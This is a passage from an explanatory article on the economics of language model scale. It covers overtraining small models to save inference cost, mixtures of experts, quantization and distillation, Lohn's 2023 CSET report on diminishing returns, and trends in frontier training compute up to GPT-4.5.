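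These constants come from the faulty 2022 fit. The corrected constants from Epoch AI's replication strengthen the case for a smaller model. With them, a 13-billion-parameter model needs only 0.26 trillion training tokens to be compute-optimal. For 2 trillion tokens of use, the best model with the same loss has 6.1 billion parameters, is trained on 0.74 trillion tokens, and saves 29%.

### When the forecast of use is wrong

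A developer has to settle N and D before training, when Q is only a guess. The next table shows the lifetime computation, in units of 10²² FLOP, for three models with the same loss. Each is the best choice for a different forecast:

| Model | No use | 2 trillion tokens | 10 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion parameters (planned for no use) | 4.5 | 9.7 | 30.5 |
| 7 billion (planned for 2 trillion tokens) | 5.2 | 8.0 | 19.2 |
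| 4.5 billion (planned for 10 trillion tokens) | 7.5 | 9.3 | 16.6 |

A moderate error in forecasting use wastes little computation. A developer who plans for 2 trillion tokens and gets 10 trillion uses 16% more computation than necessary, as does one who plans for 10 trillion and gets 2 trillion. Ignoring use altogether can waste much more if the model becomes popular. Choosing the 7-billion-parameter model over the 13-billion one risks wasting at most 0.7 × 10²² FLOP of training, while the possible saving has no upper limit.

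Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, calculate the break-even point for two models of equal quality by dividing the smaller model's extra training cost by its saving per token. For the 7-billion and 13-billion models, that is about 0.6 trillion tokens. They also note that the expected saving depends only on the average forecast, while the chance of saving anything depends on the whole range of outcomes. In a hypothetical case, a model has an 80% chance of processing 0.1 trillion tokens and a 20% chance of processing 5 trillion. The average is 1.08 trillion, so the smaller model has the lower expected cost, but there is an 80% chance that it will be more expensive overall.

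The derivation also assumes that Q does not depend on the model. Sardana and colleagues noted that a smaller model of equal quality may attract more use because it answers faster. Demand should depend on quality too, and a developer who cares about profit would choose the loss as well as the size. In *The Thermodynamic Costs of Simple Linear Regression*, D'Ambrosia, Daniels and colleagues (2026) analyzed this choice for a very simple model, a straight line through the origin. Because some error remains however much data is used, they found conditions in which more training data was not worth the energy it used, even with demand rising as the error fell. Nobody has measured how demand for a language model responds to its loss, so applying this result to language models is a guess.

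### Counting money instead of FLOP

To allow for the time that chips lose reading memory, Sardana and colleagues repeated their calculation in dollars. They assumed that chips reach 50% of their peak speed in training and in reading prompts, but only 1% in writing replies. An average request had 70 tokens of prompt and 215 of reply, as in a large set of real conversations. Training ran on GPUs that rented for $1.50 an hour, and use ran on a cheaper version at $1.10, with the parameters stored at lower precision. On these assumptions a FLOP spent writing a reply costs about 18 times as much as one spent in training, and the best models shrink much further:

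| Model under Chinchilla's rule | Tokens processed for users | Size with least computation | Computation saved | Size with lowest cost | Money saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 0.2 trillion | 5.4 billion | 2.6% | 2.9 billion | 34% |
| 13 billion | 1 trillion | 8.3 billion | 8.5% | 4.3 billion | 49% |
| 30 billion | 5 trillion | 16.4 billion | 16% | 8.6 billion | 58% |
| 70 billion | 10 trillion | 41.6 billion | 12% | 21.5 billion | 54% |

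In the last row, the cheapest model needs 27 trillion training tokens, more than six times as many as the 70-billion-parameter model it replaces. The dollar figures depend heavily on the assumption that chips run at 1% of peak speed in use, which applies when they serve very small batches. If larger batches raised that to 20%, a FLOP would cost about the same in use as in training, and the savings would fall toward those in the computation column.

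### How small a model can go

In July 2023, before the Databricks work appeared, Epoch AI's *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* had asked how far a developer could push the exchange. Call the computation per token I, which is 2N, and the training computation T, which is 6ND. Chinchilla's formula then becomes

loss = E + A / (I / 2)^α + B / (T / 3I)^β

For a fixed loss, this gives a curve of possible pairs of I and T. Epoch AI treated trading one for the other as efficient until saving another 1% of one would take 6% more of the other. Within that limit, a developer could cut the computation per token about fivefold by using about 16 times as much computation in training. The smaller model would save computation overall only after processing about 56 times as many tokens in use as the larger model was trained on, or about 78 trillion tokens for a replacement for Chinchilla.

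The same report covered pruning, which means setting the smallest parameters to zero and training again. In image models, repeated pruning removed about 90% of the parameters with no loss of performance, but took about five times the training computation. A model can also make up for less training by spending more computation on each answer, for example on longer reasoning. Epoch AI estimated that 10 to 100 times more computation per answer could replace a tenfold increase in training. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, later compared this estimate with results on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. To reach the same score, models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP needed about 1.6 million tokens, and models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP needed about 111,000. The weaker models used about 14 times as many tokens,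 but the ratio in computation would be smaller if they also had fewer parameters.

Chinchilla's formula sets a minimum model size for any target loss. At or below that size, the formula's size term alone uses up the permitted loss, so the model cannot reach the target however much text it is trained on. Matching the 13-billion-parameter model in the example takes at least about 1.3 billion parameters. The researcher Harm de Vries had suggested a much higher limit, about 30% of the size that Chinchilla's rule recommends. DeepMind's runs were not enough to settle which limit was right, because few of them went beyond 100 tokens per parameter.

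Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter, without repeating any text. Only the smallest model reached 10,000 tokens per parameter, while the 2.5-billion-parameter model stopped at 500 and the 6-billion-parameter model at 20. Loss kept falling in every case, as did average error on more than 20 tests, with no sign of a plateau.

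However, when the group fitted Chinchilla's formula only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter, the formula overestimated the gains from training on more text. Each time they added longer runs, the fitted curves became flatter, and no version fitted the smallest model's longest runs well. The tables above therefore overstate the savings at several hundred tokens per parameter, and nobody has measured by how much at the sizes companies deploy.

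More recent work makes very small models look better when a model makes several attempts at a problem and only one has to succeed. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) held both the training computation and the computation per question fixed, so smaller models could make more attempts. On LAMBADA, which tests predicting a passage's last word, a 37-million-parameter model with about 3,100 training tokens per parameter got 27 attempts, and at least one was right 49.9% of the time. The best model trained near Chinchilla's ratio had 455 million parameters and got only two attempts, and it succeeded 27.3% of the time. Extra attempts help only if there is a way to recognize the right one. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters. Earlier research had found that overtrained models are harder to fine-tune. In this experiment, fine-tuning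 somewhat lowered the best number of training tokens per parameter, but small overtrained models still did better on all three fine-tuning tasks.

### LLaMA and its successors

Meta acted on the idea before anyone had published the arithmetic. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, argued that the model to prefer at a given level of performance is "not the fastest to train but the fastest at inference". Chinchilla's rule called for about 200 billion tokens for a 10-billion-parameter model, and Meta found that a 7-billion one was still improving after a trillion. It released four sizes in February 2023. The last two columns give accuracy in percent on HellaSwag (the likeliest next event) and Natural Questions (general knowledge):

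| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | HellaSwag | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 6.7 billion | 1.0 trillion | 149 | 76.1 | 26.1 |
| LLaMA 13B | 13.0 billion | 1.0 trillion | 77 | 79.2 | 31.9 |
| LLaMA 33B | 32.5 billion | 1.4 trillion | 43 | 82.8 | 36.0 |
| LLaMA 65B | 65.2 billion | 1.4 trillion | 21 | 84.2 | 39.9 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 80.8 | 35.5 |
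| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1.7 | 78.9 | 29.9 |

LLaMA 13B beat GPT-3 on most of the tests with a thirteenth of the arithmetic per token, and it ran on a single GPU. GPT-3 was easy to beat because, by Chinchilla's rule, it had been trained on far too little text. LLaMA 33B's result is more surprising, since it scored higher than Chinchilla on both tests with less than half the parameters. The two models were trained on the same number of tokens, so Meta's choice of text and its changes to the transformer design must have helped. However, even LLaMA 65B was a few points behind Chinchilla on MMLU's exam questions, and Touvron and colleagues suspected that they had used too few books and academic papers.

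Later releases went much further. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the smaller Llama 3 models as trained far past the compute-optimal point in order to save computation in use. The figures below come mostly from Epoch AI's *Training tokens per parameter* and from *Synthetic Pretraining Tracker*, a public table of open-weight models, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download. Where a model is a mixture of experts, the active parameters are in brackets:

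| Model | Released | Parameters, billions | Training tokens, trillions | Tokens per parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | July 2023 | 7 | 2 | 286 | 286 |
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 70 | 2 | 29 | 29 |
| Llama 3 8B | April 2024 | 8 | 15 | 1,875 | 1,875 |
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 70 | 15 | 214 | 214 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 | 15.6 | 39 | 39 |
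| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 (37) | 14.8 | 22 | 400 |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 109 (17) | 40 | 367 | 2,350 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | May 2025 | 0.6 | 36 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Qwen3 32B | May 2025 | 32 | 36 | 1,125 | 1,125 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1,000 (32) | 15.5 | 16 | 484 |
| OLMo 3 32B | November 2025 | 32 | 6 | 188 | 188 |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 744 (40) | 28.5 | 38 | 713 |

The lifetime-cost condition can also be solved for the amount of use that would make each model's design the best choice. With the refitted Chinchilla constants, this is about 190 trillion tokens for Llama 3 8B, 66 trillion for Llama 3 70B and 17 trillion for Llama 3.1 405B. These figures are rough because Meta trained on different text and the formula is unreliable at such high ratios. Their order is what one would expect if Meta built the small models for heavy use and the largest for quality.

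There are probably other reasons for the high ratios besides expected use. Alibaba trained every size of Qwen3 on the same 36 trillion tokens. Once it had prepared that text for the larger models, training the 0.6-billion-parameter version on all of it took about 2% of the computation that the 32-billion version took. Bian and colleagues add that developers often choose a model's size to fit the memory of the device it will run on, then train it on all the text they have.

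According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the number of training tokens per active parameter has grown by a factor of 3.1 a year since 2022. By August 2025, recent models had about 20 times Chinchilla's ratio. Overtrained models also did well against larger ones. According to SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up*, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, trained on 18 trillion tokens, came close to OpenAI's GPT-4o with about a sixth of the parameters of Llama 3.1 405B.

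For the largest open models, the number of training tokens per parameter depends heavily on whether one counts all parameters or only the active ones. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has a trillion parameters and was trained on 16 tokens for each, slightly fewer than Chinchilla's rule calls for, but on 484 for each active parameter. Chinchilla's experiments used only models in which every parameter is active, so they do not show which count to use.

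### Shape and speed

Under the lifetime formula, models of the same size cost the same to run. Bian and colleagues timed open models on one GPU, one request at a time, and found that response times could differ 3.5-fold between models of the same size. MiniCPM-1B, with about a billion parameters, was slower than the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Much of the difference came from the number and width of the models' layers. A chip has to process the layers one after another, so the time rises in proportion to their number, but it can do the arithmetic within a layer in parallel. Among small models, widening the layers added almost no time.

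The group also thought it impractical to base a design on a guess about lifetime use. They set limits instead on the number of parameters, the amount of text and the time per answer, and looked for the lowest loss within those limits. For this they needed to know how shape affects loss, so they added a factor to Chinchilla's formula:

loss = (E + A / N^α + B / D^β) × (1 + ε × R^γ)

R is the model's width divided by its number of layers, and ε and γ are fitted constants. Shape has only a small effect on loss, as Kaplan and colleagues had found, but including it improves the forecasts. The average squared error on the runs fell from 0.0033 with Chinchilla's formula to 0.0006.

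The group used the law to design Morph-1B, a wide and shallow model with about a billion parameters. It produced answers 1.8 times faster than open models of similar size, with about the same accuracy on tests. The gain is probably smaller for a provider that uses large batches, because the delay each layer adds is then spread over many users.

### Mixtures of experts and lower precision

Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model from the French company Mistral, has 47 billion parameters but uses only about 13 billion for each token, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). It matched the quality of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 with less than a fifth of the arithmetic per token.

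The gain persists in newer models. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 16 billion parameters, 2.8 billion of them active. Before post-training, it averaged 76.7 on a set of standard benchmarks, ahead of OLMo-3-7B, in which all 7 billion parameters are active. By the 2N rule, it needs 40% as much arithmetic per token as OLMo-3-7B. At two bytes per parameter, it takes up 32 gigabytes, compared with 14 for OLMo-3-7B, so it is cheaper only for a provider with enough simultaneous users to spread the cost of that memory.

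Mixtures of experts may also need more varied text. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) compared ordinary models with mixtures that had the same number of active parameters and up to nine times as many in total. It reports that the mixtures overfit more to repeated data, meaning that they start to memorize it and gain less from seeing it again. This matters for overtraining, which uses up text quickly.

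Developers can also store each parameter with fewer bits, which is called quantization. Training usually uses 16 bits per parameter, and a provider can round the parameters to 8-bit integers before putting the model into service. NVIDIA's A100 GPU does up to 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second and 624 trillion 8-bit ones. Rounding therefore halves the time the chip needs to read the parameters and do the arithmetic, so each token costs about half as much. The best batch size stays the same. A model of Chinchilla's size then fits on one 80-gigabyte GPU instead of two, although with little room for users' caches. Sardana and colleagues included 8-bit rounding in their dollar estimates and described it as common and as having no effect on quality.

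After these changes, the number of parameters says little about what a model costs to run:

| Model | Parameters, billions | Active, billions | Arithmetic per token, billion FLOP | Memory at 16 bits, gigabytes | Memory at 8 bits, gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 30 | 3 | 6 | 60 | 30 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 32 | 32 | 64 | 64 | 32 |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 | 70 | 140 | 140 | 70 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 | 37 | 74 | 1,342 | 671 |

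Qwen3 30B-A3B and OLMo 3 32B are almost the same size, but OLMo 3 32B takes about ten times as much arithmetic per token. DeepSeek-V3 has nearly ten times as many parameters as Llama 3 70B but needs about half as much arithmetic per token.

The count of active parameters can depend on whether it includes the table that turns input tokens into numbers. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a model with 31.7 billion parameters. NVIDIA's method excludes the table and gives 3.31 billion active parameters. Including it gives 3.75 billion, 13% more.

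### Distillation

Overtraining, mixtures of experts and lower precision all make a model with a given pretraining loss cheaper to use. Distillation instead changes what the model learns from. A larger model, the teacher, generates text or answers, and a smaller one, the student, trains on them. The student can learn to imitate the finished text or to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token, which carry more information. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the text and the teacher scores each token. The cost per token still depends on the student's size, but the student performs better than if it had been trained on ordinary text.

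The last stage of Instella-MoE's post-training was on-policy distillation from several teachers. The finished model averaged 73.2 on tests of instruction following, reasoning, mathematics, code and conversation, higher than the open models with similar or larger numbers of active parameters that its developers compared it with. Its post-training also included other methods, so the share of the gain that came from distillation is unknown.

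Developers also use model-written text in pretraining. According to *Synthetic Pretraining Tracker*, it made up about 5.5 trillion of the 10 trillion training tokens for Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, and 8 trillion of the 17 trillion for Trinity Large, Arcee's mixture-of-experts model with 13 billion active parameters. Generating this text also takes compute. Assuming, for illustration, that the model that wrote Trinity Large's 8 trillion tokens had 30 billion active parameters, generating them took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, more than a third of the 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train Trinity Large.

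Rephrasing web pages as training data does not need a strong teacher, because the facts are already in the pages. NVIDIA used Qwen3 30B-A3B to do this for Nemotron 3 Nano, a model of about the same size. But teaching a student to solve problems it could not solve before requires a teacher that can solve them. A company that sells a small distilled model has therefore paid for a large one as well, or relied on another company that did. The developer of the strongest model has no stronger teacher to use. Meta used no text written by other language models to pretrain Llama 3.1 405B, its largest open model at the time.

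## The CSET report on cost and the preference for smaller models (2023)

By 2023, developers were overtraining small models to save on running costs while still spending more and more on their largest ones. Andrew Lohn's *Scaling AI* (2023), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), was the fullest early argument that this growth in spending would slow. Lohn reasoned that each gain in performance costs more than the last and that larger models also cost more to run. He added that people were already choosing smaller models even when larger ones were free, and that growth in training computation seemed to be slowing.

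Lohn was writing for policymakers, who were debating a six-month pause on larger models and limits on chip sales to rival countries. The case for either measure depends on how much progress comes from computing power alone. He expected performance to keep improving as models grew, but at a sharply rising price. He wrote of running costs: "If a smaller model can do the job, then it will be preferred."

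### A dollar curve for coding

Lohn started from OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's coding ability, which plots the average log pass rate on 23 short Python problems against training computation. He converted computation into dollars by assuming that GPT-4 cost $100 million, and converted the log pass rate back into a probability of success. On the resulting curve, a $10 million model writes a working program in 64% of attempts and a $100 million model in 74%. By extrapolation, a $1 trillion model would reach just over 91%.

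The 64% and 74% lie within the range of models that OpenAI trained. The 91% is a projection to 10,000 times GPT-4's budget, and it depends on the shape of the curve. OpenAI's formula has no ceiling below 100%, and if it passes through 64% and 74%, it reaches 94% at a trillion dollars. Lohn's lower figure fits a curve with an added constant that stops the pass rate at about 95%. The two versions are hard to tell apart until the budget is far beyond anything a company has spent:

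| Training cost | Pass rate, no ceiling | Pass rate, ceiling near 95% |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 64% | 64% |
| $100 million | 74% | 74% |
| $1 billion | 82% | 81% |
| $10 billion | 87% | 86% |
| $100 billion | 91% | 89% |
| $1 trillion | 94% | 91% |

In November 2023, the record on the full test was 94.4%, held by a system that used GPT-4 with extra techniques for programming. Lohn calculated that matching it through scaling alone would cost more than a quadrillion dollars. Without an assumed ceiling on performance, the estimate falls to about $1.6 trillion. No company could budget for either amount, and the estimates differ more than 600-fold, so the data provide very little information about the cost of the last few percentage points.

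Another difference is that the record covers all 164 problems in the test, while the curve covers only 23, the third-easiest of OpenAI's six groups. GPT-4 scored 67% on the full test, seven points below its score on those 23.

Computation has become cheaper too. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that AI chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023. After three years at that rate, the computation that Lohn priced at a trillion dollars would cost about $300 billion, though returns to additional computation still diminish.

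Whether a rise from 74% to 91% is small depends on the task. Suppose a task needs 20 such programs, all correct, and failures are independent. A model that succeeds 74% of the time would finish the task about once in 400 tries, and one that succeeds 91% of the time about once in seven. Lohn acknowledged that small improvements might unlock valuable or dangerous abilities.

A developer can also get a similar rise without a larger model if the user can check programs by running them. Two independent attempts from the $10 million model would produce at least one working program 87% of the time, more often than a single attempt from the billion-dollar model. The true gain is smaller because real attempts are not independent, as a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same hard problems.

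### What small models score now

Small models have since passed both GPT-4 and the 2023 record. IBM's *granite-4.1-3b*, the public page for an open model released in April 2026, gives results for three sizes. HumanEval+ is a version of the same test with more checks on each program, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions:

| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
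| Granite 4.1, 3 billion parameters | 81.7% | 76.8% | 31.7% |
| Granite 4.1, 8 billion | 85.4% | 79.9% | 42.0% |
| Granite 4.1, 30 billion | 88.4% | 85.4% | 45.8% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 67% | | |

*rStar-Coder* (2025), from Microsoft Research Asia and two Chinese universities, describes a 7-billion-parameter model that scores 95.9% on HumanEval, higher than the 2023 record and anything on Lohn's curve at a trillion dollars. The team collected 37,754 programming-contest problems with known solutions and had GPT-4o write new problems based on them. QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length, then wrote several solutions to each new problem. The team kept a problem only if most of its solutions gave the same outputs on a wide range of inputs. This left 418,000 problems and 580,000 worked solutions, on which the team trained existing Qwen models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

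HumanEval scores have become less trustworthy over the same period, because the problems have been public since 2021 and have entered training text. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested this by letting four base models (models with only pretraining) keep writing after they had answered a question. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced other HumanEval problems word for word, with their reference solutions and a spelling mistake from the original. It reproduced 96% of the test, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%. Marking every reproduced problem wrong lowered ERNIE's score from 100 to 3.66. The adjusted score is a lower bound, since the model might have solved many of those problems without having seen them, but the original score has almost no value as evidence.

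Filtering out exact copies of test questions can leave reworded versions in the training data. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for items that pose the same task as a test question in different words. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, another test of short Python functions. Standard filters combined removed 0.57% of these near-copies. When they trained a model on rewritten versions of half of MBPP, its score on the other half rose by 7 points, while scores on related tests mostly did not improve.

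Contamination probably inflates the benchmark scores of small models more than those of large ones. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) reports much lower contamination scores for the largest models and suggests that they rely less on memorization because they generalize better.

For that reason, the stronger evidence for small models comes from LiveCodeBench, a test whose makers keep adding new contest problems. The rStar-Coder training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on this test from 17.4% to 57.3%. The 1.5-billion-parameter version reached 40.1%, ahead of GPT-4o. These small models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, so they save less per answer than their size suggests.

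Lohn's curve describes one recipe, OpenAI's in 2023, with everything but computation held fixed. It forecast that recipe's results well but was a poor guide to what a given sum of money would buy three years later. Better recipes also help large models, though, as Lohn noted when he expected GPT-4's programming add-ons to work with bigger successors. IBM's three models share a recipe, and the largest still leads on all three tests in the table. Its lead over the smallest is 7 points on HumanEval and 14 on the harder science questions, so a test on which small models already score near the top understates the value of size.

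### The cost of running a larger model

Lohn's estimate of running costs combines Chinchilla's rule, under which the best model size grows roughly as the square root of training computation, with a cost per token proportional to size. A developer who spends 100 times as much on training therefore gets a model that costs 10 times as much to run. In dollars per thousand tokens, Lohn's formula is

running cost ≈ 2.35 × 10⁻⁵ × √(training cost)

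For a model that cost $100 million to train, the estimated running cost is about $0.24 per thousand tokens. OpenAI was charging $0.12 at the time, so Lohn concluded that the company might be recovering only half its running cost.

The formula is based on the time a GPU takes to read the model's parameters. Lohn's fit to Chinchilla's results gives a $100 million model about 568 billion parameters, which take up 1.14 terabytes at two bytes each. An NVIDIA A100 GPU reads about 2 terabytes a second, so one pass through the model takes 0.57 seconds. (Lohn's appendix has 2 gigabytes a second, which must be a slip, because it would make the answer $230 instead of $0.23.) At a rental price of $1.45 an hour, that comes to $0.00023 per token, or $0.23 per thousand tokens. Using more GPUs does not change the cost, because the time falls as fast as the hourly bill rises.

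The weak point is that one user pays for the whole pass, whereas batching shares the cost among many users until arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. Lohn's appendix on training costs assumes that the same GPU does 163 trillion operations a second. At that speed, the 1.14 trillion operations for one token take 0.007 seconds and cost $0.0000028. The cost per thousand tokens then depends on the number of users in a batch:

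| Users in the batch | Cost per thousand tokens |
|---|---|
| 1 | $0.23 |
| 8 | $0.029 |
| 32 | $0.0071 |
| 82 or more | $0.0028 |

The floor is about one-eightieth of Lohn's estimate. Providers do not reach it because of users' caches and idle chips, but a batch of eight would still have put the chip cost at about a quarter of OpenAI's price.

Lohn cited two outside checks, but neither establishes the actual cost. One was Google's report that 64 of its chips took 1.9 seconds to write 64 tokens with PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model. From the chips' rental price, he calculated a cost of $0.76 per thousand tokens. But this calculation repeats the assumption that the chips write only one reply at a time. If they wrote 64 at once, the cost would be $0.012 per thousand tokens.

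Lohn also checked his estimate against a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that each chat cost single-digit cents. To get near that figure, he assumed that GPT-4 was smaller than Chinchilla's rule implied and that OpenAI stored its parameters with fewer bits. Together, these assumptions lowered his estimate to $0.04 per thousand tokens. But Altman was talking about a whole chat, which can run to several thousand tokens.

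The square-root relationship does not depend on any of this, because the cost per token is proportional to model size at any batch size. Combining this with the coding curve gives the trade-off that Lohn had in mind:

| Training cost | Parameters | Coding pass rate | Cost per thousand tokens, one user | Cost per thousand tokens, full batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 180 billion | 64% | $0.072 | $0.0009 |
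| $100 million | 568 billion | 74% | $0.23 | $0.0028 |
| $1 billion | 1.8 trillion | about 80% | $0.72 | $0.0088 |

Whether the larger model is worth its price depends on how many users share each pass. For a 300-token program with one user per pass, the $100 million model costs 4.7 cents more than the $10 million model and succeeds 10 percentage points more often, so each additional working program costs 47 cents. With full batches, each additional working program costs about 0.6 cents. Many users would hesitate to pay 47 cents, but few who need a working program would object to 0.6 cents.

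The square root also depends on Chinchilla's rule. Overtraining improves a model without raising its cost per token, and Lohn expected companies to do it.

### Downloads as a measure of demand

To measure what people use, Lohn collected download counts on July 7, 2023 from Hugging Face, the main public repository for open models. Models with just under a billion parameters had hundreds of millions of downloads a month, while larger ones had tens or hundreds of thousands. The two most popular language models had 110 million and 561 million parameters, and each had more than 40 million downloads a month. The 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's first LLaMA had 25 times as many downloads as the 65-billion-parameter version.

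He warned that the counts might be biased because the most capable models were closed, so people who needed them would not show up on Hugging Face. Only about 10% of the repository's models listed their parameter counts, but these accounted for just over half of all downloads.

The two most popular models were BERT, which Google released in 2018, and XLM-RoBERTa, which Facebook released in 2019. Neither is a chatbot. Programmers use them to sort text into categories, pick out names or power a search engine, and many other programs download them automatically. Their popularity shows that much language processing needs only a small model, but not that people preferred small models to ones like GPT-4 for tasks such as writing essays.

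The LLaMA comparison is better, since the four models do the same job and differ mainly in size, but it still counts downloads rather than use. A company might download the 65-billion-parameter model once and serve a million people with it, while a hobbyist downloads the 7-billion one and tries it for an evening. If every copy generated the same number of tokens, the small model would generate 25 times as many in total but use only 2.6 times as much computation, because it is about a tenth of the size. If each copy of the large model generated more than 25 times as much text as each copy of the small one, the large model would lead in both tokens and computation.

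The LLaMA figures show that people who run models on their own hardware care about fitting them on one GPU, and the 7-billion-parameter version fits easily. People who pay for a model by the token do not face that limit. Direct data on which models they choose has been available only since 2025.

Lohn gave two other reasons to expect smaller models to spread. The first was that some tasks gain little from size, such as translation into languages with little written text, where the shortage of examples limits any model. The second was distillation, which trains a small model on a larger model's outputs. Stanford researchers had used a few hundred dollars' worth of ChatGPT's outputs to train Alpaca from the smallest LLaMA, and human raters judged it about as good as ChatGPT. Other researchers soon found that Alpaca had learned the style of the answers more than their content, and later methods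 narrowed the gap again.

A company can justify an expensive model by using distillation to train many cheap ones from it. But if a few hundred dollars of the model's output is enough to train a cheap one, competitors can do the same without paying to develop the original.

### Growth in training computation

Lohn and Musser (2022) noted in *AI and Compute* that one of the largest models of 2020 had used 600,000 times as much computation as a landmark model of 2012, or growth of about 5.3 times a year. They argued that this pace could not last long. In the 2023 report, Lohn argued that growth was slowing. He took Epoch AI's database and kept only models that had used at least 10% as much computation as the previous record holder. A bent line, steep at first and then flatter, fitted these models far better than a straight one. He also pointed out that the gaps between OpenAI's models had doubled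 from about 250 days to 500 and then to 1,000.

Epoch AI repeated the analysis in May 2024 with more data, and defined frontier models as the ten largest training runs at any time, which is less sensitive to outliers. It also found that growth slowed around 2018, but the later rate was still 4.2 times a year. Including AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing systems from 2017 that had used exceptionally large amounts of computation, lowered that rate to 3.3. For the largest language models alone, growth had been about 5 times a year since mid-2020. Epoch AI tentatively suggested that growth slowed because early researchers had been using far less computation than they could afford, and once they caught up, growth depended on building large dedicated clusters, which takes longer.

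So Lohn was right that growth had slowed, but the slowdown came well before 2023 and did not continue. *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, still gives 5 times a year for frontier language models since 2020, a total increase of about 10,000-fold. Training costs have grown 3.5 times a year, more slowly than computation because chips have become cheaper. Here are some of the largest runs, mostly from Epoch AI's estimates:

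| Model | Released | Training computation (FLOP) | Compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 3 |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 22 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 24 |

If training compute had grown 5 times a year from GPT-4, it would have reached 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in February 2025, the amount xAI used for Grok-3. The estimates for GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 are much less precise, and Epoch AI inferred the one for GPT-4.5 from its benchmark scores. An undated Epoch AI summary lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, though it was barely larger than Grok-3. Developers disclose so little about their newest models that larger runs may be missing from the public record.

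Spending on computing has not slowed either, although Lohn thought companies had become more reluctant to increase it. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These totals include experiments and the cost of serving customers as well as the training of large models.

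His point about diminishing returns has held up better than his point about investment. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked its competitors' improved training methods. If so, the result reflects training methods as much as model size.

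Growth in training computation may still slow for a reason that Lohn did not consider. Epoch AI found that about a third of the growth since 2018 came from longer training runs, whose length has grown by a factor of about 1.4 each year. Runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and on current trends developers will reach that limit around 2027. After that, they can keep up the pace only by adding chips at a faster rate.

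## GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and the move to longer reasoning (2024–2025)

On February 27, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, the largest model it had sold. Less than seven weeks later, it announced that it would withdraw the model from its API, the paid service that lets other companies' programs use its models. GPT-5, released in August, cost far less to use than GPT-4.5 and probably took less computation to train.

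Developers had meanwhile found another way to improve performance, which was to use more computation on each answer by having the model reason at length or make many attempts. This approach, called test-time compute, made smaller models much better at mathematics and programming, but it also made them generate far more tokens, and customers pay for each token.

### GPT-4.5

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) describes the model as a product of more pretraining, with more computation and data. GPT-4.5 did not reason at length before answering, and Axios' *OpenAI debuts GPT-4.5, its biggest model yet* (2025) quotes OpenAI's plan to make it the company's last such model.

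OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4.5's parameter count or training computation. In an interview reported by The Decoder, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that the model was at the "next order of magnitude" and that its gains matched the company's predictions. From benchmark scores, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5 used about three times GPT-4's total computation. It also estimated that the final training run used 40,000 to 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, each about three times as fast as the older A100, for 90 to 165 days. If the chips ran at 38% of peak speed, as those that trained Megatron-Turing NLG did, the run took roughly 1 to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 5 to 24 times GPT-4's estimated total. That range fits Chen's description better than the benchmark-based estimate does. OpenAI had not published the model's pretraining loss, so outsiders had to judge it by its task scores.

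The launch post compares GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model at the time, and o3-mini, a smaller model that reasons at length. Scores are in percent:

| Test | What it tests | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
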